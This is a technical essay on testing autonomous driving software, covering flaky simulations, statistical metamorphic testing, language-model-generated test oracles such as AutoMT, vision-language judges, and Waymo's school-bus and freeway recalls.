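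Flaky tests can also make a useless repair look successful. If a developer sees this scenario fail, changes the software and reruns the test, it will pass nine times out of ten even if the change did nothing.

Testers therefore have to measure a failure rate instead of relying on a pass-or-fail oracle, and somebody has to decide which rate is acceptable. They also need to know why the results vary. If a collision depends on whether another car arrives a fraction of a second earlier, the same thing could happen on a real road, and a failure rate of one in ten is a serious fault. But if the result depends on a bug in the collision sensor, the car may have done nothing wrong.

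A perfectly repeatable simulator has a different weakness, because it runs only one of many possible versions of the scenario. If a car would crash in a tenth of slightly different versions, the test will either always pass or always fail. To avoid this, testers can deliberately vary the starting positions and record the random seed so that they can repeat any failure.

### Violations caused by chance

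Suppose a metamorphic relation requires that a car which completes a trip safely on a dry road also completes it safely in light rain. Suppose also that the car collides in 10% of runs, whether or not it rains. In a pair of runs, the probability that the source run (dry) passes and the follow-up run (rain) fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Over 200 such pairs, the tester would see about 18 violations, none of them caused by rain. If rain raised the collision rate to 30%, a single pair would show a violation with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so most pairs would not reveal the problem.

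The same problem affects measured outputs. Suppose the gap that a car leaves beside a parked van varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the relation allows the gap to change by up to 0.3 metres. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28 metres. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 29% of pairs break the relation even if the alteration has no effect. A search that favours large violations, as CoCoMEGA does, makes this worse because it favours pairs with large random differences.

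Statistical metamorphic testing avoids this by running the source test and the follow-up test many times each and checking the relation between the two distributions of results. With ten runs of each, which takes 20 simulations instead of two, the difference between the average gaps has a standard deviation of 0.09 metres and exceeds the 0.3-metre limit by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

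If the relation requires the two distributions to be the same, the tester can use the Mann–Whitney U test, which Osikowicz and colleagues suggest for comparing flaky results. The test compares every source result with every follow-up result and counts how often the follow-up result is larger. With ten runs of each, there are 100 comparisons, and the count should be near 50 if the alteration has no effect. At the usual 5% significance level, a count of at most 23 or at least 77 indicates a difference.

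Pass-or-fail results require many more runs because each result carries less information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 10% to 30%, a tester needs about 62 runs of each scenario. At five minutes per run, a pair of scenarios takes about ten hours.

With enough runs, even a harmless change of two centimetres becomes statistically significant, so the tester still needs a tolerance. A tester who checks 200 pairs at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms, and should confirm each reported violation with new runs. If the test finds no significant difference, there may have been too few runs to detect one.

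Shortening a failing test can make the failure quicker to reproduce. Engineers often use delta debugging, which removes parts of a long test for as long as it still fails. If the test is flaky, a shortened version may pass by chance, leading them to keep parts that don't matter. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically, but only where a decision depends on it. In experiments with a lift system and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If the same held for driving, and shortening raised a failure rate from 10% to 50%, a tester would need five runs instead of 29 for at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

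### Replaying the planner on its own

Huai and colleagues found that the planning components of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, are deterministic, meaning they produce the same path when given the same messages in the same sequence. Their tool, DeFT, uses this to reproduce a failure without rerunning the whole simulation.

During a simulation, DeFT records the messages that the components exchange. Afterwards, it works out which messages the planner used for each path. They must have been published before the path was, newer messages are more likely than older ones, and the planner never goes back to an older message of the same kind. DeFT then feeds the reconstructed inputs to the planner in order, so that its memory of earlier steps is also restored, and compares each new path with the recorded one. If (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xᵢ′, yᵢ′) are the planned positions at the same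 moment i, the distance between the paths is

√( Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² + (yᵢ − yᵢ′)² ] ).

The team used eight test generators to create 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision. They simulated each scenario nine more times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. DeFT reproduced the faulty path for all 658 every time. It also reproduced 97% of all recorded paths exactly, while rerunning the simulations reproduced fewer than 1%. For Autoware, the team checked only whether DeFT could reproduce planned paths, and it usually could.

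Reproducing a failure with DeFT took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the simulation until the failure reappeared. These figures exclude the time needed to reconstruct the inputs. With that time included, DeFT took about as long as one ordinary simulation, so it saves time mainly when developers repeat a test often or the failure is rare.

A replay shows that the planner would make the same mistake again, but not how often the situation arises. It is also a weak test of a repair. In DeFT, the test passes once the planner no longer produces the faulty path, but the new path might lead to a different collision, which recorded messages can't show. The replay also doesn't test perception, since the planner receives a finished list of obstacles.

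Replay could still reduce the number of runs needed for metamorphic testing of the planner. A tester could alter a recorded input, for example by adding a parked car far from the route, then run the planner once on each version and compare the two paths. Because the planner is deterministic, variation between runs couldn't cause a violation.

### Why agreement between simulators can hide faults

Another remedy is to run each scenario in several simulators and trust only the failures that occur in all of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) applies this idea in MultiSim, a tool that searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails. In one example, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. MultiSim runs each candidate road in two simulators and favours roads that cause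 failures in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

That result shows that MultiSim finds failures that recur elsewhere, but it doesn't support the team's assumption that the remaining failures were simulator errors. A fault can appear in only one simulator if it depends on something the other doesn't model, such as a tyre losing grip or low sun dazzling a camera.

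*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much can be lost by keeping only the results on which simulators agree. The study ran 592 scenarios in pairs of simulators, one that modelled the vehicle's physics in detail and one that was faster and simpler. For Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, the detailed simulator also supplied LiDAR data, while the simple one gave the software the exact position of every obstacle. A failure caused by poor LiDAR detection therefore couldn't occur in the simple simulator.

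The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, usually because the car passed in both. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. The study's figures imply that at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the simple one, so a tester who counted only failures found in both would have discarded the rest. This estimate holds despite an inconsistency in the study, which says that most disagreements were failures seen only in the detailed simulator but gives precision and recall figures that imply the opposite. Two equally detailed simulators would probably agree more often.

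Flakiness makes two simulators even less likely to agree on a failure. Suppose a real fault causes a crash in one run out of ten in each simulator. If the tester runs the scenario once in each, the probability that both runs crash is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, assuming the runs are independent. Requiring agreement would therefore miss the fault in most of the cases where a single simulator would have revealed it. To compare the simulators fairly, the tester has to repeat the scenario in both and estimate a failure rate for each.

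*SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, uses disagreement to choose which simulator to run. A classifier predicts whether the two simulators will give the same verdict, and the tool uses the simple one only if agreement is likely. In the same time, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, all of them confirmed in the detailed simulator. The tool still missed some failures. When the team reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator on the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario.

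## AutoMT: language models that turn traffic rules into tests

In nearly all of the earlier cases, people wrote the metamorphic relations and had to find source tests that suited them, since a relation about school zones cannot be tested on a motorway drive. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, describes the manual work of finding relations and building tests as a long-standing obstacle to wider use of the method. AutoMT, the tool presented in *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), uses language models for both tasks. It turns traffic rules into relations, picks one that suits a recorded drive and creates the follow-up test. T. Y. Chen, who co-wrote the AutoMT paper, also co-wrote the 1998 report on metamorphic testing.

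Earlier researchers had simply asked ChatGPT for metamorphic relations. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write five relations each for a self-parking function. Experts gave the two sets average scores of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 for correctness, and 1.0 and 1.6 for novelty. AutoMT instead gives its models a written rule and a fixed vocabulary.

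### The red-light rule, step by step

Liang and colleagues went through official rulebooks and picked out 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. One rule says that a driver facing a steady red light must stop before entering the crosswalk or intersection. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each rewrite the rule in three parts:

- Given: the car is approaching an intersection.
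- When: AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside.
- Then: the car should slow down.

The models choose the road type, the change and the expected behaviour from lists that the team compiled with a language model and two driving experts. GPT-4o then answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the rule supports it. The version with the fewest "no" answers goes into AutoMT's database.

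The relation only requires the car to slow down, although the rule requires it to stop. AutoMT's final check covers only slowing down, turning left, turning right, and keeping the current speed and steering. The weakening came from Liang and colleagues, who used this same translation as the worked example in their instructions to the language models.

Next, GPT-4o describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects in frames from a recorded drive. AutoMT adds the recorded speed and steering, and searches the database for relations that fit. If several do, it gives priority to the one it has used least. For a car driving towards an intersection in daylight, it might retrieve the red-light relation.

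An image model then paints a red light into a frame. For changes to the whole scene, such as rain, a different model repaints the frame. A video model uses data on the car's motion to turn the edited frame into a one-second clip of ten frames.

Finally, six driving networks predict speed and steering for the original and altered clips. Four process one frame at a time, and two process several. AutoMT takes each network's median prediction over each clip and checks whether the predicted speed is far enough below the original in the altered clip.

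One second is short for this purpose. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so a good driver 80 metres from the light may not have started braking yet. Another difficulty is that the networks learned to predict the recorded car's speed, and a network that sees several frames can estimate this from how fast the scene moves past. If the video model keeps the original speed when it generates the altered clip, such a network can estimate the speed correctly and still violate the relation.

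### Good relations, failed edits

Three experts in metamorphic testing rated whether they agreed that the relations matched the rules. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. The detailed percentages are consistent with 90 ratings for each place (30 relations rated by three people), although the paper says the experts reviewed all the rules.

A relation can match a rule and still fail in some situations. One expert objected to a relation that required the car to slow down when AutoMT added a 50 km/h sign, because the car might already be driving below that speed. Another relation required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, which would be wrong for a stationary car. Liang and colleagues reply that AutoMT's search avoids such cases by choosing drives that fit the relation.

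The follow-up tests did much worse than the relations. A test counted as valid only if it passed three automatic checks. The table compares AutoMT with nine hand-written relations from earlier research, which used the same image tools.

| Share of tests that passed | AutoMT, Germany | AutoMT, California | Hand-written, Germany | Hand-written, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type unchanged | 98.9% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
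| Requested edit visible | 46.4% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 38.9% |
| Relation logically consistent | 89.8% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 40.7% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 38.8% |

Most invalid tests were invalid because the requested change didn't appear in the picture. Writing better relations can't fix this, because tests from hand-written relations had the same problem. AI models also checked whether the tests were valid, so a test marked "valid" may still contain an error that a person would notice.

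*SANE* (2026), which describes a tool for testing language models that act as judges, explains why good relations don't guarantee good tests. The relation must fit the intended behaviour (A), the generator must really make the change (Z), and the relation must apply to that particular case (I). The probability that all three hold is

Pr(A) · Pr(Z | A) · Pr(I | A, Z).

If 93% of relations fit but only 46% of edits succeed, at most about 43% of the tests can be sound. This figure does not account for whether the car was already below the speed limit.

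AutoMT's main advantage is the variety of its tests. Its valid tests contained 46 kinds of change, including a dust storm and a school bus with flashing lights, while the hand-written relations covered nine. It also reported more violations for all six networks in both places, with rates of 9.1% to 27.8%, compared with 4.9% to 16.3% for the hand-written relations. But a higher rate is an improvement only if the extra violations are real faults, which depends on AutoMT's oracle.

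### A tolerance set by the tested networks

AutoMT uses the spread of predictions across all six networks to determine how large a drop in speed must be to count as slowing down. For "slow down", the new speed must fall below the lower end of a range calculated from that spread. For "keep current", both speed and steering must stay within the range.

The paper doesn't give an exact formula for the range. To illustrate the problem, suppose it extends one standard deviation on either side of the networks' average for the original clip.

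| Original predictions (m/s) | Normal range (m/s) | Result of slowing from 10 to 9.7 m/s | Result of slowing from 10 to 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.8, 10, 10, 10.2, 10.4 | 9.7 to 10.3 | pass | pass |
| 6, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14 | 7.4 to 12.6 | violation | violation |

In the first scene the networks' predictions are close together, so a 3% drop counts as slowing for a red light. (The lower end of the range is 9.74 m/s before rounding.) In the second the predictions vary widely, and even a 25% drop isn't enough, but the network that predicted 6 m/s passes without reacting to the light. Each network's result also depends on the other five. Replacing the least accurate network with a better one would narrow the range and change some of the other networks' results.

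Errors that the networks share are harder to detect, and all six learned from the same recordings. If they all predict speeds 3 m/s too high near crosswalks, the range of their predictions is narrow but centred on the wrong speed. All six then pass a relation that requires the car to keep its speed.

Programmers make a similar mistake in ordinary software. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes a test in an air traffic control simulator that checked whether the width of an aircraft's holding pattern was within 6% of the expected value. Changing a speed from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected value from published procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 deliberately inserted faults.

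Canedo warns that the width of a tolerance can also come from the software under test. None of the simulator's tests had that flaw, but AutoMT's tolerance does. DeepTest had a milder version of it, giving less accurate networks a wider margin but centring that margin on a human driver's steering angle. AutoMT could avoid the problem by fixing its tolerances in advance or calculating them from human drivers' speeds in similar scenes.

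### Fifteen drivers as the reference

Liang and colleagues also checked AutoMT's verdicts against human judgement. They randomly selected 118 valid tests and asked 15 licensed drivers whether the predicted speed or steering was reasonable, given the change in the scene. The table shows the results as shares of all cases.

| | Drivers found the motion unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
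| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% (true violations) | 14.8% (false alarms) |
| AutoMT reported none | 19.0% (missed faults) | 36.9% (true passes) |

AutoMT and the drivers agreed in 29.3 + 36.9 = 66.2% of cases. Precision, the share of reported violations that the drivers considered faults, was 29.3/44.1, or about 66%. Recall, the share of the drivers' faults that AutoMT reported, was 29.3/48.3, or about 61%. The paper calls 14.8% and 19.0% the false positive and false negative rates, but these are shares of all cases. The false positive rate is normally the share of acceptable cases that are flagged, here 29%, and the false negative rate is the share of faults that are missed, here 39%.

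Some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. AutoMT reported violations in 44.1% of cases and the drivers saw faults in 48.3%. If the two had been unrelated, they would have agreed in

0.441 × 0.483 + 0.559 × 0.517 ≈ 0.502

of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore

κ = (0.662 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.32.

AutoMT's verdicts give some indication of what drivers find unreasonable, but a developer who relied on them would spend a third of their investigations on false alarms and miss two in five faults.

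However, the drivers were an unreliable reference because they agreed only weakly with one another (a multi-rater kappa of 0.25). The shares in the table are consistent with 1,770 individual ratings (118 tests by 15 drivers) but not with 118 majority verdicts, so every split among the drivers lowers AutoMT's score. If the drivers had split 12 to 3 on every test, which is slightly more agreement than the study found, an oracle that always sided with the majority would have matched only 80% of the ratings. AutoMT's 66.2% should therefore be compared with a limit of roughly 80%, not 100%.

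The drivers also gave ratings on a five-point scale, and only those above "neutral" counted as reasonable. A driver who wasn't sure therefore seems to have been counted as seeing a fault, which would make AutoMT appear to miss more faults than it did. Reporting the tests on which nearly all the drivers agreed would have made the results clearer.

The red-light rule produced one of the missed faults. When AutoMT added a red light, the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers had expected the car to stop. Liang and colleagues explain that end-to-end models rarely predict a speed of zero because their training data contains few such examples. That may be why the car kept moving. The oracle missed the fault because the relation omitted the word "stop" and only required the car to slow down.

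A better check would be whether the car can still stop in time. To stop within d metres while braking at a m/s², a car must be travelling no faster than √(2ad) m/s. At 20 metres and a comfortable 3 m/s², the limit is about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. A car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h at that distance satisfies AutoMT's relation but can't stop comfortably before the line. The calculation requires the distance to the line, which a simulator provides but a generated video doesn't. Liang and colleagues plan to connect AutoMT to a simulator through CoCoMEGA.

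In one of the false alarms, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed. The drivers thought the speed was safe for those conditions. Liang and colleagues still maintain that a car should slow down in snow, but the need to slow down depends on how fast the car was already going.

### Where an oracle's authority comes from

AutoMT missed faults more often than it raised false alarms. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, found a similar imbalance when they reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as test oracles. Weak or missing checks came up as a problem in 38 studies, and checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour came up in only 11. These figures count how many studies mentioned each problem, not how often it occurred. False alarms are also easier to notice because somebody has to investigate them, whereas testers find weak checks only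 if they look for them.

Only 13 of the 83 studies inserted faults into the software to see whether the oracle would catch them. Most compared the generated oracle with an existing one, which shows whether the two are similar but not whether either works well. Only two studies were about autonomous driving.

Mughal and Bilal argue that testers should first ask what they could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. It might be a written specification, a second program, a person or only what the language model learned in training. Just over half of the studies used no written specification. AutoMT has one for its relations, since a tester can look up the traffic rule. But its tolerance depends on the networks being tested, and other AI models judge whether each test is valid, so a developer may accept the rule and still dispute a reported violation.

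Language models can also write a relation that looks right but is wrong. Qian and colleagues give an example from a library that reads YAML, a text format for data. Under one generated relation, adding spaces to the end of a file should never change its meaning. In certain text blocks it does, so the relation raised false alarms. ChatGPT corrected the relation for inputs like the examples it had been given, but other inputs still caused false alarms.

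The share of false alarms varies greatly between relations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a study that applied metamorphic testing to language models, checked 937 violations by hand and found false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. In AutoMT, 34% of reported violations were false alarms, but this average may hide similar differences. If testers knew the rate for each traffic rule, they could drop or repair the worst relations.

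### Asking a model to judge the driving

A vision-language model could also judge a drive directly, without a metamorphic relation. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nvidia in *DriveJudge*. They collected 33,577 two-second samples of human driving that had scored badly under fixed rules, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in context. In one example, a car crosses into the opposite lane to get around roadworks.

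GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the samples correctly at one threshold, but answering "reasonable" every time would have done as well, because 76.7% of the driving in the test set was reasonable. A better measure is how often the judge scores a reasonable drive higher than an unreasonable one. GPT-5.4 did so 48.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 did so 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fixed rules reached 57.7%, even though the team had deliberately chosen samples on which those rules did badly.

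DriveJudge, the system that Sun and colleagues built, reached 78.9%. It divides the work between a model and ordinary code. A fine-tuned vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules matter, and the code measures how well the car followed them. The overall score is

S = Σ gₘwₘsₘ / Σ gₘwₘ,

where sₘ is the score for rule m, wₘ is the rule's weight, and gₘ is its relevance from 0 to 1. Suppose a car scores 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for progress and 0 for keeping its lane, with equal weights. Fixed rules give it 0.67. If the model decides that lane-keeping doesn't matter beside roadworks, the score becomes 1. The measurements stay precise, and a person can see which rules the model set aside. But if it wrongly sets aside lane-keeping on an empty road, the violation disappears from the score.

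When choosing the better of two paths, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 agreed with people about 55% of the time, and DriveJudge agreed 83% of the time. *DriveCritic* (2025) reported 76% for an earlier model trained for this task.

A model that judges a car's behaviour may also be influenced by seeing what the car did. To avoid this, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, showed their model only the start of each clip and had it predict what the car should do. A fixed rule then compared this prediction with the car's motion. On 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate ones, compared with 54% and 7% for a model that judged the whole video at once. A fault in the driving software can shift AutoMT's tolerance, but it can't shift the expected action in this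 method, which comes from the scene and not from the car's behaviour.

Calibration with labelled examples can also help. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two general-purpose models in the CARLA simulator. They initially identified only about 5% and 39% of unsafe cases, but both identified nearly 90% with an added classifier and calibration. The study did not cover failures to yield or to obey traffic lights, partly because reliable labels for them are hard to obtain, and these are among the cases for which testers most need an oracle.

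Testers can also apply metamorphic relations to the judge. If they negate a yes-or-no question, the answer should be reversed, and if they blank out the image, the judge should no longer answer confidently. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, ran both checks on six small open models (up to about 8 billion parameters). The best model answered 78% of questions about driving in bad weather correctly, but the models were close to chance on negated questions and made confident driving decisions when the image was blank. These results may not apply to larger models.

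### Driving models that use language

Some newer systems drive with a vision-language model, and a good driving record doesn't prove that such a model uses its camera. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models on overhead pictures of a simulated motorway. When a picture is mirrored across the direction of travel, decisions to move left and right should swap. The best model swapped them correctly only 13% of the time. A conventional image-processing program did so every time, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

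Four of the six models nevertheless crashed in only one of 12 simulated drives. One of them answered "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions, which is safe in that simulator and requires no vision.

The study also shows why such tests need repeated runs. Another model changed its answer in 77% of cases when the researchers replaced the camera picture with a blank one. This doesn't show that the model depends heavily on its camera, because it also changed its answer in 79% of cases when they showed it the same picture twice.

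If a model follows spoken or written instructions, testers can change the words instead of the scene. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated robots. A robot should move in nearly the same way when told "grab the apple" as when told "pick the apple", but in a clearly different way when told "don't pick the apple".

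*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to cars. It started a simulated car twice in the same situation with a different instruction each time, such as turning left and going straight on, both of which the car could carry out safely. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the individual score is (s₁ + s₂)/2 and the paired score is s₁s₂. A car that always turns left has an individual score of 50% and a paired score of zero. Each instruction has its own explicit test of success, so a car can't pass merely by behaving differently in the two runs.

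The six main systems carried out few instructions in CARLA. The best individual score was 12.2% and the best paired score was 1.0%. You et al. emphasise that 93.2% of the successes had no successful counterpart, and conclude that the systems lack reliable control through language. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a system succeeded in 7% of runs at random, 93% of its successes would have no successful counterpart even if it never ignored an instruction.

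The results on recorded drives are more convincing. For 441 pairs of instructions, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average. The paths that four models planned for the same pairs differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, so changing the instruction hardly changed where the car would go. Ordinary driving scores don't reveal this. In simulations reconstructed from real roads, one system had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it didn't complete any of the pairs.

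## Waymo's recalls: clear rules, and failures found on the road

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. In autumn 2025, some of these cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. By law, drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so there is little doubt about what the cars should have done. Anyone who watches a video can tell whether a car did it. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but some cars still passed stopped buses afterwards.

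### The fault and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta about a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which happened on 22 September. The car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

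Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, after updating all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a standard form that manufacturers have to complete. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

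The update made the car prioritise waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions may have been better in other situations. The fault came from combining the two, so a test of either one alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions. It did not tell the public what had changed in the prediction software, whether a learned model made the new predictions, or whether anyone had tested the August release with stopped school buses.

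### More incidents after the update

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars. In a letter dated 20 November, the school district listed 19 incidents in which Waymo cars had passed its buses. The Washington Times reported that five of them happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In one incident, according to a passage of the letter quoted by GovTech, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and would file a recall.

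The five later incidents are weak evidence that the update failed, because it did not reach the last cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. But the incidents continued, and by late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

At least one of these had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant was acting as a human oracle and gave the wrong answer. A simulation that tests only the driving software, or assumes that remote staff always answer correctly,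 can't reveal this failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

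NHTSA must know of incidents beyond Austin's list of 23, because at most about nine of those could have happened after 17 November. Its finding shows that the problem continued, but not that the update had no effect, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. For example, if cars had passed 20 buses in the two months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it, most of the incidents would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by two thirds. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents or whether the update was adequate.

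### Why a clear rule was not enough

A simulator can record whether a bus's stop arm is out and whether the car is moving, so a test for this violation is as simple as the traffic-law checks described earlier. The rule has exceptions, such as for oncoming traffic on some divided roads, but a tester can write those down too. It is harder to produce the situations in which the software breaks the rule.

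Such situations are rare in ordinary driving. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations over seven weeks amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. The rate of violations was probably higher, because many would have gone unrecorded. Even so, a test driver covering 100 miles a day would need about 33 years to drive 1.2 million miles.

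Simulated tests may miss this fault even if every one includes a stopped bus, because the fault appeared only when the software also classified the car as being in somebody's way. If the simulated road is wide and empty, the car may wait correctly every time.

Testers don't need a metamorphic relation to judge the result here, but the alterations used in metamorphic testing could still help. A tester could start with a simulated trip in which the car waits correctly for a school bus, then place a city bus behind the car, narrow the road or let the school bus roll forward slightly. The car must stay where it is in every version while the stop arm is out. An engineer who knew about the feature for priority vehicles would have had good reason to try the city bus.

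### Retesting after an update

CoCoMagic's method of running two versions through the same scenarios would have suited the August release. Testers could have simulated school-bus encounters, once with the old predictions and once with the new, and looked for cases where only the new version drove on.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the fault is gone. By the same calculation as for flaky tests, a tester needs almost 3,000 successful encounters to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses per school day, that rate would still mean about one violation a day. To show a rate of at most one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 successful encounters.

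A simulator can run that many encounters, but the calculation applies only if they resemble those on real roads. For example, simulating a hundred thousand encounters on the same wide street won't reveal failures that happen on narrow streets.

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out the correction and began six days later, after what it described as successful validation. It has not published the tests. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded all of Waymo's relevant tests and simulations, the measures used to judge them, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that last figure, nobody outside Waymo can calculate its cars' failure rate per encounter. Companies that don't answer such a request can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

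### Closed freeway lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed several more recalls in 2026. The table lists the dates and vehicle counts for the recalls over school buses, freeways and hand signals.

| Filed | Problem | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus is still stopped | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
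| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; Waymo has stopped freeway driving |
| 19 November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped when directed by an officer | apparently 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The freeway problems came back twice after Waymo had taken measures against them. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, describes these events and the software update that followed. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

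Waymo said the May events happened because the software gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different tests, because the first concerns the car's decisions and the second its perception. Waymo didn't state how many events each fault explained.

The affected systems dated back to March 2022, so there is no sign that a recent update introduced this fault. Comparing the new software with the old might have revealed the school-bus fault, but it may not have revealed this one because both versions could have failed. Testers would have needed to simulate the right arrangement of signs and cones and check the car's behavior against the explicit rule that it must stay out.

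Incidents continued after the update. Citing the November filing, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

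California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. It applies to both driverless testing and public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the two November recalls. Rivers gives the number of cars as 4,488, the entire fleet with fifth- and sixth-generation software. The Machine Record notes that some press coverage gave 3,871, which is the number in the June filing.

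The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A metamorphic relation suits this case. If an officer tells a car to wait, and a passing lorry hides the officer for two seconds, the car should still be waiting when the officer reappears. A test in which the officer stays visible would miss the fault.

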